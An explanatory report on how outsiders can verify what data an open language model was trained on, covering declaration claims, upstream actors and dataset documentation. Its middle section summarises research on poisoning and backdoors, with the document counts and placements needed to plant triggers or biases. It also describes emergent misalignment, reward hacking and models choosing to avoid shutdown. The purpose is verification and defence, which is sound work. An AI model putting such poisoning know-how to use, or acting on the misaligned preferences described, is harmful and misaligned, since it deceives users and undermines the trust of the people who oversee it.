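# Checking what data a community-built open language model was trained on

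## What has to be checked, and who could have shaped the model

A language model is a program that continues text. What it writes depends on its weights, which are often billions of numbers. Training sets these numbers by making the program repeatedly predict the next piece of text in a large collection of documents called the corpus. An open language model is one whose weights anyone can download. Large companies release many of them. Universities, public institutes, non-profit groups and small firms build others, and some of these builders also publish the corpus, the training code and copies of the model saved during training, so that outsiders can study how the model was made.

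The outsiders still depend on the word of whoever ran the training (the trainer). A trainer who publishes a corpus beside a file of weights is claiming that the weights were trained on that corpus, but the download includes no proof. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) point out in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* that users have to take a model's description at face value, because nothing prevents the publisher from lying in it. A verifier is an outsider who tries to check the trainer's claims without trusting the trainer.

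### How an open model is made

Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) describe in *OPEN-1B* how their company, Gensyn, assembled the training data for a small model of the same name. They combined four public datasets into a corpus of 332 million documents. Web pages supply 80% of the text, program code 12%, and scientific and mathematical writing the rest. The team left most of the quality control to the groups that had made the datasets and added only three filters: a minimum score for educational value in one of the web collections, a licence and size limit for code, and the removal of empty documents.

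Pretraining comes next. The weights start as random numbers. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and feeds them to the model in batches. The weights change after each batch, and each change is called a training step. Open-1B took 80,957 steps, most of them on batches of about 4.7 million tokens. A program derives everything that looks random in this process from a single number, the random seed. Open-1B's seed was 42, and it determines both the starting weights and the order of the documents.

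The trainer saves the weights at intervals, and each saved copy is a checkpoint. Ai2, a non-profit research institute, released five small models on 30 November 2026, and *Introducing Olmicro*, its announcement of them, reports 1,707 checkpoints, mostly 1,000 steps apart. Gensyn published one for every 100 steps of Open-1B. The spacing matters because a verifier can find out what happened between two checkpoints only by repeating that stretch of training. Gensyn also published a hash for every step. A hash is a short value that software computes from a file. Changing one character of the file produces an entirely different value, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same value. A trainer who publishes a dataset's hash before training therefore commits to that dataset, since any later swap would show.

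Pretraining often has several phases. Ai2 first trained the Olmicro models on between 423 billion and 5.07 trillion tokens, depending on size, then on 100 billion tokens of more carefully chosen text, then on another 100 billion to help the models handle long documents. The two later phases supply about a third of the smallest model's pretraining text, so a check that covered only the first phase would miss a large part of the data.

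Pretraining produces a text predictor. Post-training turns it into an assistant and determines much of how it behaves. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages for a pair of models built by Swiss public institutions. The team trained both models on example conversations, then on long ones. Next came reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones, and then preference alignment, which pushes the model toward the better of two responses. The smaller model went through one more stage, guided by a published charter of values. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) lists nearly the same stages for another model, but with preference training before reinforcement learning.

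The trainer then uploads the files to a hub, a website that hosts models and datasets. The best known belongs to Hugging Face (2026), which counted more than 2 million public models and over 500,000 public datasets there in 2025. Many of the models are modified versions of others, so a person who downloads "an open model" may well get one that several people have revised in turn. People fine-tune a downloaded model by training it further on their own data, quantize it by rounding the weights to shrink the file, or merge it with other models by combining their weights. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's count of 151,448 derivatives for Qwen, the open models of the Chinese company Alibaba, with roughly 180 to 210 new repositories a day through the first seven months of 2026.

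### Degrees of openness

How much a verifier can do depends first on what the trainer published. Trainers of open-weight models release the weights but not the training data. Most of the strongest downloadable models are open-weight, including DeepSeek's V4. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable releases and found none with the data recipe that the Open Source AI Definition requires. The documents released with open-weight models don't make up for the missing data. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) scored 41 releases on 24 kinds of information about pretraining. The 27 open-weight releases averaged 5.19, and none gave enough detail to reconstruct the data. DeepSeek's score fell from 6 to 3 over successive releases. The 14 releases with open data and code averaged 16.07, though Islam and Zaman acknowledge that some of the difference follows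 from how the two groups were defined.

A fully open model, such as Apertus 1.5, adds the training data, the code and intermediate checkpoints. Its makers list every dataset with its version and licence, and they keep a separate repository for each stage of post-training. Xu and colleagues write that readers can trace every claim in their report to something they released. That is an advantage, but tracing works only if the released items are the ones used to make the model. A dishonest trainer could release a clean corpus with weights trained on a different one. Even a verifier with the money to repeat the training could not expose the switch just by comparing weights, because an honest repetition on ordinary software also produces slightly different weights.

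For Open-1B, Donaghy and colleagues claim a further degree, "fully auditable", meaning that anyone can re-run a chosen training step and compare the result with the published one bit for bit. The audit covers pretraining. No equivalent exists yet for a model that has been through the stages Apertus went through. This gap matters because those stages do the most to shape a model's behavior.

### Three claims about the data

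*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) uses D for the data that the trainer declares and D* for the data that the trainer actually used. A trainer can make three different claims.

- Inclusion: a given text x is in D*.
- Exclusion: a given text x is not in D*.
- Completeness: D* = D. The model saw the declared data and nothing else.

The last of these means little unless D is more exact than a list of sources. Gensyn published about 450 billion tokens and trained on 400 billion, so roughly a ninth of the published text was not used in training. A list also gives a document one entry whether the model trained on it once or five hundred times, so Choi and colleagues treat D as an ordered sequence. D must also include the data behind any earlier model that the new one was built from. Apertus 1.5 began from the weights of Apertus 1.0, so its data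 includes the 15 trillion tokens used to train the older model. Reinforcement learning is harder to include, because the model produces part of its own training text during training and the trainer cannot declare that text in advance. Choi and colleagues exclude it from their method for this reason.

Testing for inclusion does not establish completeness. Suppose a trainer declares one million documents and secretly adds 100. A verifier draws 1,000 documents at random from the declared million, applies a test that we assume never errs, and finds that all 1,000 were in the training data. The verifier can say with 95% confidence that the trainer left out no more than about 0.3% of the declared corpus, or 3,000 documents. But the verifier has learned nothing about the extra 100, since none of them was on the declared list. Testing the whole million would not help either, because the result would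 be the same whether the trainer had added no documents, 100 or a million.

Ignoring order and repetition, D* = D requires that everything in D is in D* and that everything in D* is in D. Inclusion tests provide evidence about the first condition. The second requires that no text outside D is in D*, and nobody can check every text in the world outside D.

Choi and colleagues saw the same thing in an experiment. They trained GPT-2, a small, old language model, and added undeclared data to one of the run's 18 segments: either 50% more text of the same kind or 5% program code. They then measured how strongly the model had memorized a 1% sample of the declared text. By this measure, the altered runs looked just like the unaltered one. Training the suspicious segment again did expose the additions, but it took much more computation, and they concede that their defences would still miss a modest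 amount of data added in a few segments. A trainer might also leave out declared data, either skipping safety data to save money or dropping 100 documents and adding 100 others so that the totals still agree.

Exclusion claims come up when someone asks whether a model was trained on a particular copyrighted book, or on the questions of an exam it later passed. Meiklejohn and colleagues propose that trainers commit to their datasets in a form that later allows a proof that a given text is, or is not, in the committed set. This is useful, but the proof covers only the committed dataset, D. It applies to the model only if D is the same as the data actually used in training, D*. An exclusion claim about the model therefore also needs either evidence that D is complete or statistical evidence from the weights.

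### Who acts upstream

Several groups can shape a model before a user runs it. For a verifier, the important thing about each group is whether its work is inside the declared data D, where a careful reader could in principle find it, or outside D, where reading the data can't reveal it.

Four fifths of Open-1B's text comes from the web, and anyone who can put a page where a crawler will collect it can contribute to a corpus without the trainer's knowledge. Site owners can also shape a corpus by withdrawing their pages. The Apertus team honours requests to keep crawlers out and applies them retroactively to older collections.

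The people who build and contribute to datasets can also shape a model from the inside, and they have more power than the author of any single page because many trainers reuse their work whole. *SwaFlow* (2026) trained a suite of research models on the Dolma 3 Mix corpus and then on the Dolci instruction dataset, both built by other people. Gensyn relied on the filters of its four sources, so it adopted those groups' judgments about what counts as good text. Part of this influence is hard to see even in a fully published corpus, because the documents that a filter removed are missing from it.

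The makers of teacher models can also shape a model, because its trainers use the teachers' outputs as training data. Apertus 1.5 learned its preferences from responses that a pool of models had written and a judge model had scored. The responses are in the published data, so this influence is also inside D, although a reader may not recognize it.

The trainer can shape the model through the declared data, by choosing the sources, their proportions and the charter. The trainer can also add undeclared text, start from undisclosed weights or edit the weights by hand after the last step. "The trainer" is rarely one person. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite press reports from October 2024 that ByteDance had fired an intern for interfering with a training run, and they list several attacks on PyTorch and TensorFlow, the software most groups use for training. D* can therefore differ from D even when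 the people who signed the declaration believe it is accurate.

The declared data doesn't cover anything done by people who re-upload the weights. Most re-upload them for ordinary reasons. Unsloth, for example, is a community account that publishes smaller and easier-to-tune versions of other groups' models, and it is the third-largest source of derivatives in Hugging Face's count. But an impostor could do the same. Meiklejohn and colleagues describe accounts with names that imitate reputable organizations. They also describe researchers who found 1,681 leaked access tokens for Hugging Face, any of which might have let a stranger upload files under somebody else's name. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that open-weight models are often modified and redistributed many times, across several countries, which makes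 it easier for a single actor to introduce harmful behaviour and harder to establish afterwards who was responsible.

### Two questions

The verifier has to check whether the trainer used exactly the declared data, and whether that data contains covert influence, meaning text that someone planted or shaped to change the model's values or behaviour without a reader noticing.

Even if the trainer used exactly the data it published, someone else could have shaped the model through that data. Suppose someone plants a hundred pages praising a company on sites that a public crawl collects. The trainer, unaware of them, publishes the corpus that contains them and trains on exactly that corpus. Every check of completeness passes, but the model may still favour the company. Donaghy and colleagues grant that their audit "does not eliminate biases from the model", but they add that it makes an auditor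 certain which biases may be present. That seems too strong, because the auditor is certain only of which documents were present. Somebody still has to find the influence among 332 million documents, which would take a single reader more than ten years at one document a second. Software is far faster, but someone has to be able to tell it what to look for.

Conversely, a verifier can learn about a model by reading a corpus only to the extent that the model was trained on that corpus. Finding no problems in D reveals nothing about the weights if D* is something else. Small differences between the two are the hardest to detect. Choi and colleagues accept that any check that uses much less compute than the original training will almost certainly miss a false declaration that differs from the truth in only a few documents, and they aim to catch larger deviations. Whether a verifier can accept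 that limit depends on how much a few documents can affect a model.

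## How little data is enough to change a model's behaviour

For at least one kind of behaviour, 250 documents are enough. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents (texts planted to change how a model behaves) into each training corpus. The documents were meant to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular phrase, called the trigger. In this case, the backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise.

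Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the corpus, such as 0.1%. On that assumption, larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more text. Souly and colleagues used about 20 training tokens per parameter (weight), so their largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as their smallest. The number of poisoned documents needed still hardly changed, and 250 were enough at every model size, while 100 were not.

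| Parameters | Training tokens | Share made up by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The team reports the first and last of these shares, and the other two are calculated from its average of 1,680 tokens per poisoned document. It measured success by perplexity, a number that rises as text becomes less predictable. Text was visibly damaged at a rise of 50, and the trigger produced rises of more than 200.

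Souly and colleagues chose gibberish, a crude behaviour, because they could measure it during pretraining. A second set of experiments used a switch from English to German, which is nearly as easy to spot. The team leaves open whether subtler behaviour, such as harmful acts in one specific context, would take more documents. They also did not show that a backdoor planted in pretraining survives realistic post-training. In a small test, 100 or more corrective examples cut the success rate of a backdoor in OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%, and similar training nearly erased one in an open model. But those examples directly countered the planted behaviour by teaching the models to answer German questions in English, and a trainer who didn't know what the backdoor does couldn't target it as precisely.

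### How the documents were spread

In the 72 main runs, the poisoned documents were scattered at random. Their spread matters to a verifier who can repeat only some of the training steps. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) proposes spot checks of this kind, and its bound on the chance that cheating goes unnoticed depends on how many steps the cheating affected. If 250 documents were scattered over Open-1B's 80,957 steps, they would affect about 250 steps, or 0.3%. If they were packed together, their 420,000 tokens would fit in a single batch and fill about 9% of it.

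It is less clear whether the poisoned texts would still work if they were packed together. Souly and colleagues varied the spread in smaller runs, which resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from its halfway point. The frequency of poisoned batches made little difference, but when a larger share of each batch was poisoned, the attack required more poisoned texts in total. The team suspects that a model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned text. When whole batches were poisoned, about four were enough at each of three points in training. Four batches of 1,024 texts contain about 4,000 texts, many more than 250, but they take up only four of the 143,000 training steps. Concentrating the poisoned texts therefore makes them easier to find by reading the data but harder to find by repeating random training steps.

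In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the dataset. With GPT-3.5-turbo, 50 to 90 poisoned examples gave the language-switching backdoor a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The order of the examples had a larger effect in fine-tuning. In tests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, poisoned examples worked best when spread evenly through training. When they came early, later training on clean data mostly removed the backdoor.

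### Preferences without a trigger

Planted text can change a model's behaviour without a trigger. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues pretrained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on corpora with a few passages favouring one company over a rival, for example Boeing over Airbus. They then tested whether each model assigned a higher probability to a statement favouring the promoted company than to the same statement with the names swapped. The largest model did so 52.5% of the time without the planted text and 63.7% of the time when that text made up 0.001% of the tokens. A hundred times as much planted text raised the figure only to 71.5%.

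These results also suggest that the number of planted tokens matters more than their share of the training data. Graf and colleagues used about 40 training tokens per parameter, so 0.01% of the smallest model's data was roughly 260,000 planted tokens, and 0.001% of the 709-million-parameter model's data was about 284,000. The shifts were 9.5 and 11.1 percentage points, although the shares differ tenfold. Other pairs in their results match less closely.

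Most of this shift disappeared after the team trained the models to follow instructions. At the 0.001% share, the largest model's shift fell from 11.2 points to 2.3. This is somewhat reassuring, but the result comes from small models and a test that measured probabilities, not what the models would write to a user.

### Broad changes from narrow data

Post-training data can change a model's behaviour on subjects the data doesn't cover. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. Some of these answers praised Nazi ideology, and others recommended violence or said that AI should enslave humans. Betley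 and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1, and weaker models barely showed the effect.

The same flawed code had no such effect on the model's answers to those questions when the users in the examples asked for it, say for a security class. A verifier therefore can't judge an example by its answer alone.

All the fine-tuning data in that experiment was bad, which a real trainer would probably notice. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, mixed the flawed code with ordinary helpful conversations. On the standard questions, GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% even when flawed code made up 90% of the mixture. But when the prompt asked for the answer in a code format, the rate was 22.3% with only 20% flawed code, and some misalignment remained at 5%. A tester who used only the standard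 questions would have missed this. Training on up to 10,000 harmless conversations after the bad data did not remove the problem. Looking inside the model may help. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes an internal "toxic persona" signal that rises when as little as 5% of the fine-tuning data is incorrect.

The exact misalignment rates are somewhat unreliable. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that a rate depends on the questions, the model that grades the answers and the cut-off score. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that even minor details, such as the length of the responses, influence the effect. *Position* (2026) reports rates of 5.9% and 4.5% after fine-tuning on two sets of odd but harmless preferences, one aesthetic and the other scatological. A rate of 5% is therefore poor evidence that anyone planted training data, though rates of 20%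 and 50% are harder to explain in other ways.

The form of the text seems to matter too. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports misalignment rates of 17% to 35% in four open-weight models of 7 to 27 billion parameters after training on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful advice. Web pages that people had written about villains and domination did not reliably misalign the models, but question-and-answer pairs that a language model had written from the same pages did. Post-training sets consist largely of question-and-answer pairs, so these sets deserve a closer reading than their size suggests.

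### Why a low share is no reassurance

Clean data can even strengthen a planted influence. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, on 5,000 poisoned examples associated with answering one named user in German. A teacher model had written the examples, which contained no German. Training on them alone had no effect. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same kind reduced the poisoned share from 100% to under 5%, yet the model then answered in German 72% of the time when the name appeared and never when it didn't.

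The effect was smaller with examples of a model gaming the tests it was set. When all 970 examples were of this type, 6.7% of answers were misaligned under the instruction used with them in training. When only a fifth were of this type and the rest were clean, the rate was 15.7%. Under an ordinary instruction, the rate stayed close to that of the model before this training.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the poisoned examples the task and the trigger always occur together, so training can't tell which of them goes with the trait. Clean examples show the task without the trait, which leaves the trigger. For clean examples of the same kind, the model predicts that the fraction of the trait appearing after the trigger is

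L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + n)),

where p is the number of poisoned examples, n is the number of clean ones, and a and c are constants for how strongly the task and the trigger resist being linked to the trait. With the constants the team chose for illustration (a = 50, c = 1,500), 5,000 poisoned examples give L = 0.03 alone and 0.76 beside 100,000 clean ones. Adding clean data raises L while the poisoned share falls.

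The experiments used small language models and tested only fine-tuning. Unrelated clean data removed the German effect altogether, and the effect weakened when there were so many clean examples that a typical batch held less than one poisoned example. Still, with 100,000 clean examples, the trait began to appear at about 500 poisoned ones, or 0.5%. If a verifier trains a model on a suspicious subset alone and sees no effect, the subset may still be harmful in the full dataset.

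### Ordinary text about AI

A corpus can contain a lot of text about how AI systems behave, from science fiction to safety research, without anyone planting it. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether such text shapes a model's values. They compared four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens, by asking them questions with one acceptable option and one misaligned option, such as avoiding shutdown.

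The model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned option 45% of the time. Filtering out most discussion of AI, which meant replacing about 9% of the pretraining data, lowered this to 31%. The team also added synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the tokens. Documents about misbehaving AIs raised the rate to 51%, and documents about well-behaved ones cut it to 9%. On questions for which the team had written no matching documents, those about misbehaving AIs made no difference, but those about well-behaved AIs still cut the rate from 40% to 6%.

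Some of this effect survived post-training. When prompted to give helpful, harmless and honest answers, the ordinary model chose the misaligned option 34% of the time, while the model trained on the positive documents chose it 9% of the time. The model trained on the negative documents also chose it less often than the ordinary model, possibly because early exposure to bad conduct makes it easier for post-training to correct. Timing also mattered. When positive documents were added only at the very end of pretraining and made up about 0.1% of all tokens, the rate after post-training was 15.2%, compared with 13.2% when ten times as much text was spread throughout. Some ways of adding negative documents late caused a lasting increase in misaligned choices.

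Even the smaller amount was 500 million tokens, over a thousand times the length of 250 poisoned documents. Tice and colleagues leave open whether a fixed number of documents could shift a model's values in the same way. They ran each condition only once, and multiple-choice answers are a limited measure of values.

### What a check has to find

The fine-tuning results cover models of the size that developers release, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and open-weight models of up to 27 billion parameters, although the dilution result rests on language models of 4 and 8 billion. The pretraining results come from smaller runs. The backdoor experiments stop at 13 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens, which is not far below the 400 billion tokens used for Open-1B but far below the 15 trillion used for Apertus 1.0. Any claim that 250 documents would still be enough at 15 trillion tokens is a guess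 from the trend. Casper and colleagues note that there is still no practical theory for predicting what capabilities a model will gain from a given body of training data.

For simple backdoors, a sensible threshold for judging the checks is therefore 250 documents in pretraining and 50 examples in post-training. Broad misalignment without a trigger took thousands of examples in the fine-tuning experiments, so a check too coarse to meet this threshold may still catch the data that causes it. The table uses the average of 1,680 tokens per document.

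| Planted texts | Share of a 400-billion-token corpus | Share of a 100,000-example post-training set | Result at about this count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.00002% | 0.05% | Fine-tuning: 50 to 90 examples planted a backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo (Souly and colleagues) |
| 100 | 0.00004% | 0.1% | Pretraining: too few at every size tested (Souly and colleagues) |
| 250 | 0.0001% | 0.25% | Pretraining: enough at every size up to 13 billion parameters (Souly and colleagues) |
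| 500 | 0.0002% | 0.5% | Fine-tuning: a hidden trait began to appear in Qwen3-8B beside 100,000 clean examples (Clarke and colleagues) |

Someone who reads 1,000 random examples from the post-training set has about a 92% chance of seeing at least one of 250 planted examples, or about a 40% chance if only 50 were planted. If they instead read 10,000 random documents from Open-1B's 332 million, they have less than a 1% chance of seeing one of 250 planted documents, and would then have to recognise it.

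## Reading dataset cards and the disclosures that law requires

A verifier has to start by reading the trainer's description of the training documents, because that description is the declared data D in its roughest form, and every stronger check compares D with something else. Reading it takes a few hours and no computing.

### From datasheets to dataset cards

Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018 that every dataset should come with a datasheet, as electronic components do. The datasheet's questions cover why the makers built the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, what others should use it for, and who distributes and maintains it. *Data Provenance*, a glossary entry by the data vendor Claru, traces the idea to PROV, a 2013 web standard. PROV breaks a file's history into states of the data, activities that changed it, and the people or systems responsible.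 A complete history would run from a web page through each crawl, filter and merge to the model's training file.

Publishers on Hugging Face write a shorter document called a dataset card, a text file stored beside the data. It has tags for the site's search (licence, language, size) at the top and free text below. Hugging Face does not check the card against the data, and the publisher can leave most of it blank or edit it at any time, though the site keeps earlier versions.

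Datasheets and cards mainly serve people who are deciding whether to use a dataset. A verifier needs more exact entries.

| Field | Entry a verifier can use | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Name, address and token count of each dataset or crawl | The counts should add up to the total |
| Dates | First and last day of collection | A model that knows of later events contradicts them |
| Filters | Code, thresholds and number of documents removed | Removed documents leave no trace in the corpus |
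| Licences | One for the collection and one for the texts inside it | They determine whether the trainer may publish the text |
| Synthetic share | Number of tokens in each source that a model wrote | Such text can pass on the habits of the model that wrote it |
| Teacher models | Name and version of each model that wrote or scored text | Their makers also shaped the data |
| Version identifiers | A hash, or the identifier of one saved state of a repository | Without one, the files behind the other entries may change |

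### Adding up one card

Olmo 3 is a fair test because Ai2 made it fully open and documented it in unusual detail. According to Ai2's *Model Card for Olmo 3 7B*, the 7-billion-parameter version trained on 5.93 trillion tokens from the Dolma 3 dataset. On a separate card, Ai2 links to the sources of the pool, meaning all the text the team considered for the first phase of pretraining. *Dolma 3*, a summary of the technical report, has token counts for the pool and the mix the team drew from it for training.

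| Source | Pool | Training mix | Mix ÷ pool | Where the card's link leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl web pages | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 0.55 | The pool's own repository |
| Science PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 0.83 | The pool's own repository |
| Stack-Edu code | 137 billion | 409 billion | 3.0 | Another group's dataset, no version |
| FineMath 3+ web pages | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 4.5 | Another group's dataset, no version |
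| arXiv papers | 21.4 billion | 50.8 billion | 2.4 | Another group's dataset, no version |

The five figures for the mix add up to 5.927 trillion tokens, which agrees with the 5.93 trillion on the model card. A sixth source, Wikipedia and Wikibooks, is too small to affect the total at this precision. Ai2's *Olmo 3 Pre-training* lists separate mixes for two later phases of pretraining, but the five figures already account for the model card's total, so its "training tokens" must refer to the first phase alone.

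The fourth column shows how often the trainer repeated each source. The model was trained on the average FineMath page between four and five times, so a page planted there would have had more weight in training than a page in the web crawl.

However, agreement between the totals is weak evidence. Ai2 rounds the Common Crawl figure to the nearest 10 billion tokens, so the true number could be up to 5 billion higher or lower. The rounding error in this row alone could hide roughly 12,000 sets of 250 poisoned documents, and one set of that size was enough to create a backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues.

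The next step is to trace each source to a fixed version, but only the Wikipedia link specifies one, version 1.7 of the older Dolma corpus. That corpus is itself a compilation, so a verifier would have to go back another step to find the original Wikipedia text. The links for code, mathematics and arXiv papers lead to the current contents of those repositories. Hugging Face keeps their history, so a verifier who knew the day Ai2 downloaded each one could recover the right version, but the links do not include that date.

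A verifier can avoid the links by downloading Ai2's own copy of the text, such as *Dolma 3 Mix (5.5T)*, the collection used to pretrain the larger, 32-billion-parameter model. The verifier can then read and count the declared text directly, but can't tell from the copy alone whether Ai2's version of Stack-Edu matches the one its makers published. Ai2 could have changed the text, by mistake or deliberately, while copying it.

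A card can also describe a dataset accurately without showing which parts of it a model was trained on. Ai2's *Bolmo Mix* describes the data for Bolmo, a family of models that process text as bytes. The token counts in its seven rows add up to 172.74 billion, which matches the card's stated total of 172.7 billion. But Ai2 notes that the models trained on only about 39.3 billion of those tokens, or 23%. To identify them, a verifier would need the order in which the training code fed the documents to the model.

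### How often the licences are wrong

Outsiders have checked one part of dataset documentation, the licences, on a large scale. MIT Media Lab's *Data Provenance for AI* describes how the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of legal and machine learning experts, traced more than 1,800 text datasets to their original sources, creators and licence conditions. *Data Provenance*, an online summary of the audit, puts the number at 1,858 datasets in 44 collections. Many were sets of instructions and conversations for fine-tuning, and academic institutions helped make about 69% of them.

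*Rocky Linux Founder Gregory Kurtzer Launches OpenWALDO*, citing MIT Sloan, reports that popular hosting sites omitted the licence for more than 70% of the datasets, and that more than half of the licences they did show were wrong. After the initiative traced the datasets itself, 570 (30.7%) still had no stated licence, 856 (46.1%) allowed commercial use, and 432 had restrictions. If the omission rate applies to the same 1,858 datasets, the team found more than half of the missing licences. These had been recorded originally but were lost as people copied and repackaged the data.

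The licence errors look like carelessness rather than deceit. They are still a bad sign for a verifier, because licences have legal consequences that give publishers more reason to get them right than a filter threshold. The audit did not test token counts or source lists, so its numbers don't show how often those are wrong. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024) describes the initiative's later audit, which extended the work to speech and video datasets.

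Some licence entries are correct but easy to misread. The Bolmo card lists ODC-BY, which allows reuse with attribution, for every row, including Common Crawl and arXiv. The Open Source Initiative's *Building Public Data for LLMs* distinguishes the licence on a collection, which covers the work of assembling it, from the licences on the documents inside. It notes that Dolma has an ODC-BY collection licence although three of its four main components are proprietary, and it classes arXiv as a whole as restricted. A trainer who reads "ODC-BY" as permission to republish every document could later have to withdraw the text, and verifiers would then lose the data they need.

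### Records that software can read

Checking Olmo 3 meant combining several cards and a technical report by hand. Several groups are building records that a program could compare instead.

Croissant, a format that the industry consortium MLCommons released in 2024, describes a dataset's files, their addresses and checksums, the structure of the records and the licence. Hugging Face generates Croissant descriptions automatically for many of its datasets. It takes the licence from the dataset card, so it copies any licence error on the card into the description. Croissant does not record which models trained on the dataset.

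An AI bill of materials is meant to supply that link. It extends the software bill of materials, which lists a program's components so that companies can check whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. The two main formats can now describe models. SPDX 3.0 can record that a particular model was trained on a particular dataset, and CycloneDX can include a model card that lists datasets. But most software bills of materials leave AI models out altogether, according to Anchore's *Open source AI models*, a webinar notice from a company that works on such lists.

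Apache Sourcelume is a newer attempt, designed for training data from the start. The Apache Software Foundation introduced it in August 2026, in *The Apache® Software Foundation Announces New Top-Level Projects*, as a layer for signing and publishing the metadata that existing dataset standards already provide. Nierbeck and Goodyear described its two kinds of record in November 2026, in *Tiny model, full provenance*. A dataset record covers the data's origin, the chain of people who held it, and its licence. A training record belongs to a model, points to dataset records by permanent identifiers, and gives the number of tokens from each dataset and its share of the total.

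The producer of the model also chooses one of three settings for the training record:

- "complete", which is the completeness claim, D* = D, in a form that software can read;
- "partial", which admits to a gap;
- "undisclosed", which Nierbeck and Goodyear consider worth publishing because an honest refusal is also information.

Listing each dataset's share of the tokens makes a "partial" disclosure more useful. If the listed datasets account for 92% of the tokens, a verifier knows that the trainer is withholding 8% and can ask what it is. Cards written in prose rarely show so clearly how large a gap is.

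Sourcelume does not test any of this. Nierbeck and Goodyear write that it is not a certification authority and doesn't decide whether anyone's licensing claims are true. They tried the dataset record on Mímir, a training corpus from the group Danish Foundation Models, by working through the tables in its report one dataset at a time. This showed that the format can describe a real corpus. But a record copied from a report repeats any errors in the report, and the project's signatures can establish only who made a statement.

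OpenWALDO works on training data and leaves building models to others. Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, launched it on 11 August 2026 with his company as sponsor (CIQ, *Rocky Linux founder Gregory Kurtzer builds OpenWALDO*, 2026). The project's page describes a public index kept in Git, which programmers use to track changes to code. Anyone can see who added a source, under what licence, and who changed the entry later. The texts themselves are stored elsewhere under their hashes. Kurtzer's *Why we're building OpenWALDO* adds that the index records exactly which bytes belong to each version, a record that the links for Olmo 3's code and mathematics lack.

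The project is still small. Its website lists 75.1 million documents containing 124 billion tokens, about 2% of the number Olmo 3 7B trained on, and Kurtzer concedes that the result is "not anywhere near a frontier model". Contributors asserted the licences in the index. OpenWALDO also invites companies to add private data to the public corpus and to ship a bill of materials with the resulting model. The private data is the obvious place to hide something in an open-weight model built this way, because a verifier could trace the public data to its sources but would know only what the company chose to write about the private data.

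### What a trainer has to publish

Dataset card formats help only if trainers fill them in. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) compares two voluntary standards for how much a trainer should publish. One of them, the Open Source AI Definition, which the Open Source Initiative issued in October 2024, requires the code, the weights and "data information", meaning enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system from the same or similar data. The initiative settled for this information instead of the data itself because trainers can't legally redistribute many corpora.

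The Software Freedom Conservancy, which defends free software licences, objected that an equivalent dataset is not the original one. Some developers of the Debian operating system hold that most models meeting the definition would fail Debian's rules. The Conservancy's objection is decisive for a verifier, because building a similar model from similar data may show that the published recipe works but can't show whether the trainer followed it. Even so, Mozilla's survey showed that most trainers don't meet the definition's standard.

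The Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework sorts releases into three classes. The highest, Open Science, requires 17 components, including the raw training datasets, intermediate checkpoints and log files. Hatta points out that even with all 17, someone who rebuilds the model may not get identical weights. A verifier can learn from the class how much material is available, but not whether that material produced the weights.

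Two laws require disclosure even from trainers who would prefer to publish nothing. One, the European Union's AI Act, requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. The European Commission issued a template for the summary in July 2025. Providers use it to give general information, list their data sources and describe how they processed the data. They must name the large public datasets they used and, for text they scraped, the top 10% of web domains by volume, with a lower requirement for small firms. They must also name any models on the market that generated synthetic data for them.

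The template is much coarser on size. For text, the provider ticks one of three boxes: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or over 10 trillion. Open-1B, with 400 billion tokens, and Olmo 3 7B, with 5.93 trillion, would both fall in the middle range.

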